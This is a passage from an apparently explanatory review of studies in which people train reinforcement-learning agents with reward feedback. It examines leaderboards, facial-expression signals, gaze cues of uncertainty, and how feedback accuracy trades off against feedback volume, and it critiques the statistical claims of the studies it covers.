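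People with a leaderboard trained longer and gave more feedback, and their agents performed better. Those who looked at the leaderboard more often, judging by their mouse movements, also trained longer and had better agents. The correlation between looking and agent performance was 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them. But people with a highly ranked agent have more reason to look, and longer sessions leave more time for it, so these correlations don't show that looking made the agents better.

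Adding notifications to the leaderboard raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so a few people probably trained much longer.

The researchers give different accounts of how notifications affected learning. Both papers from 2014 report no further improvement in performance. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, by the same four researchers, suggests that some people had started to teach a more complex behaviour that would suit a different way of scoring the game. For example, many versions of Tetris give extra points for clearing several lines at once, so a teacher might train the agent to wait for such a chance even if it clears fewer lines overall. In *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (2018), Li, Whiteson and colleagues write that notifications did improve learning, and that agents scored higher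 under a rule closer to what their teachers may have wanted. That is plausible, but a higher score is weaker evidence when researchers choose the scoring rule after seeing the results.

The museum study tested competition on a much larger scale. Groups of up to four relatives or friends sat in the same room, and each person trained their own Mario agent for up to 15 minutes. The researchers analysed data from 498 of the 561 participants, who were aged 6 to 72. Everyone could see a graph of their agent's scores, and about half also saw a leaderboard with the names, scores and ranks of the others in their group.

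In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Li, Hung and Whiteson report small effects. They also compared participants who were told that their facial expressions would help train the agent with participants who were not.

| Effect of adding a leaderboard | More feedback | Better agents |
|---|---|---|
| People told to use key presses only | p = 0.05, r = 0.10 | p = 0.30, r = 0.04 |
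| People also told to use facial expressions | p = 0.15, r = 0.06 | p = 0.21, r = 0.05 |

The effect size r runs from 0 to 1, and 0.1 conventionally counts as small. A study of nearly 500 people would almost certainly have detected a large benefit. Still, the museum results don't contradict those from Facebook, because 15 minutes in a museum leaves little time for a leaderboard to draw people back, and the comparison group also had the score graph.

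In the 2020 article on the same study, Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that competition significantly improved learning and helped the best teachers most. They grouped people by the game level their finished agents reached, then compared those with and without a leaderboard within each group. Like the analysis of successful Tetris teachers, this method sorts people by an outcome that the treatment may have affected, so the overall comparison is more reliable.

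They also noticed that Mario's scores rose quickly and then fell, and they attribute the fall to a change in what people were teaching. Running to the right is easy to teach and earns 100 points at the end of a level. People later moved on to harder things, such as collecting mushrooms, which earned nothing. To teach this, they had to get Mario to stop and turn back, which undid the earlier training. A falling score late in a session may therefore mean that an engaged teacher has chosen a new goal, and the designer should ask the teacher about this before concluding that the feedback has got worse.

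### Facial expressions

Another way to cope with teachers giving less feedback over time is to use signals they can give without effort. In the museum, cameras filmed every participant's face. The researchers told about half of the participants that happy and sad expressions would count as reward and punishment alongside key presses, although only the key presses trained the agents.

This instruction did not reduce the number of key presses. The agents performed slightly worse, possibly because posing distracted people, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21 without a leaderboard and 0.28 with one).

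Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether the person had pressed the positive or the negative key. They tested it on people whose videos they had not used in training.

| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% |
| Told to use facial expressions | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use facial expressions | 78% |

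Random guessing gave about 50%. Competition made people's faces more expressive, and so did telling them to use their faces.

To test whether an agent could learn from these predictions, the researchers replayed the training sessions with the predicted feedback in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, where the predictions were 73% accurate, agents learned only slightly better than from random feedback. In the fourth, where accuracy was 78%, they reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 when the replay used the real key presses reduced to positive or negative.

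These tests used only moments when someone pressed a key. They show that facial expressions give some of the same information as key presses, but not that expressions can replace key presses once the teacher stops pressing, which is when a designer would need them to. A teacher who has lost interest may have a neutral face or may be smiling at something unrelated to the agent.

### A glance that shows where the learner is unsure

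The uncertainty graph in the Tetris study did not improve the agents, but a learner can also show uncertainty through its gaze. Thomaz tested this in an online version of Sophie's Kitchen, in which players could both reward and guide the agent, Sophie. Before each action, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of its highest-rated actions. It looked at only one object when one action clearly stood out, but at four in turn when it rated four actions about equally highly.

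Thomaz compared players who saw this gaze with players who did not. Uncertainty was "high" when Sophie had three or more such actions and "low" when it had three or fewer, so cases with exactly three counted as both. The two shares overlap only in those cases, so they can be separated.

| Share of all guidance, by number of equally rated actions | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more (reported) | 36% | 48% |
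| Three or fewer (reported) | 85% | 79% |
| One or two (calculated) | 64% | 52% |
| Exactly three (calculated) | 21% | 27% |
| Four or more (calculated) | 15% | 21% |

Players who saw the gaze gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie was unsure and a smaller share when it was confident. Both reported differences were significant in one-tailed tests (p = 0.027 for high uncertainty and 0.015 for low). In a two-tailed test, the high-uncertainty result would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

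Thomaz describes this as better guidance, but the experiment measured only its timing. She does not report whether players guided more often overall, whether they clicked on the right objects more often, or whether Sophie learned faster. The gaze also gave players more time to act, because Sophie paused an extra second for each object it considered. An equally long pause without the gaze might have had a similar effect.

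Showing the learner's gaze still looks more promising than showing a graph. A glance disappears once the learner acts, so it gives people no running total to try to lower. It also relates to the choice the learner is facing, whereas the Tetris graph measured only how unfamiliar the board was. A designer could test the gaze properly by comparing it with a plain pause and measuring the accuracy of each click.

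### How much accuracy extra feedback can buy

None of these experiments measured whether the extra feedback was correct, but the formula behind Advise shows how much accuracy matters. If 80% of labels are correct, the learner assigns an action a 94% probability of being right once it has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. At 55% accuracy, the action needs fourteen more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach the same probability.

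The teacher has to give more labels than the required lead, because mistaken labels cancel correct ones. When an action is right, each label from a teacher with 80% accuracy adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the lead of correct labels over mistaken ones. A lead of two therefore takes 2 / 0.6, or about 3 labels. At 55% accuracy, each label adds only 0.1 on average, so a lead of fourteen takes about 140 labels.

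| Accuracy of each label | Lead needed for at least 94% confidence | Labels the teacher has to give, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 10 |
| 60% | 7 | 35 |
| 55% | 14 | 140 |

What counts is how far accuracy is above 50%. Halving that margin roughly quadruples the number of labels required.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for anything that increases engagement. The uncertainty graph led teachers to make 4.9 times as many key presses. With that much more feedback, a learner using Advise would break even if its teacher's accuracy fell from 80% to about 64%, and would do worse if accuracy fell further. With twice as much feedback, it would break even if accuracy fell from 70% to about 64%. The Tetris agents used TAMER, so these figures do not explain their results, but they show how quickly a loss of accuracy can cancel even a large increase in feedback.

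The calculation also assumes, as Advise does, that errors are independent, so one misjudgement does not make the next more likely. Slips of the finger and lapses of attention are roughly independent, and enough correct feedback will outweigh them. If a teacher with 80% accuracy labels the same action 25 times, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is less than one in a thousand.

When a teacher misunderstands a situation, more labels from them strengthen the mistake. Suppose another teacher is also right 80% of the time, but always judges eight out of ten situations correctly and always misjudges the other two. In those two situations, the learner assigns a 94% probability to the wrong answer after two labels and 99.9% after five. A few labels from a second person who understands those situations would help more than further labels from the first.

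Extra key presses can cause either kind of error. A teacher who presses keys at random to shrink an uncertainty bar mostly dilutes the useful feedback. But one who presses "good" every time approves every bad action the learner tries and makes the learner more confident in it.
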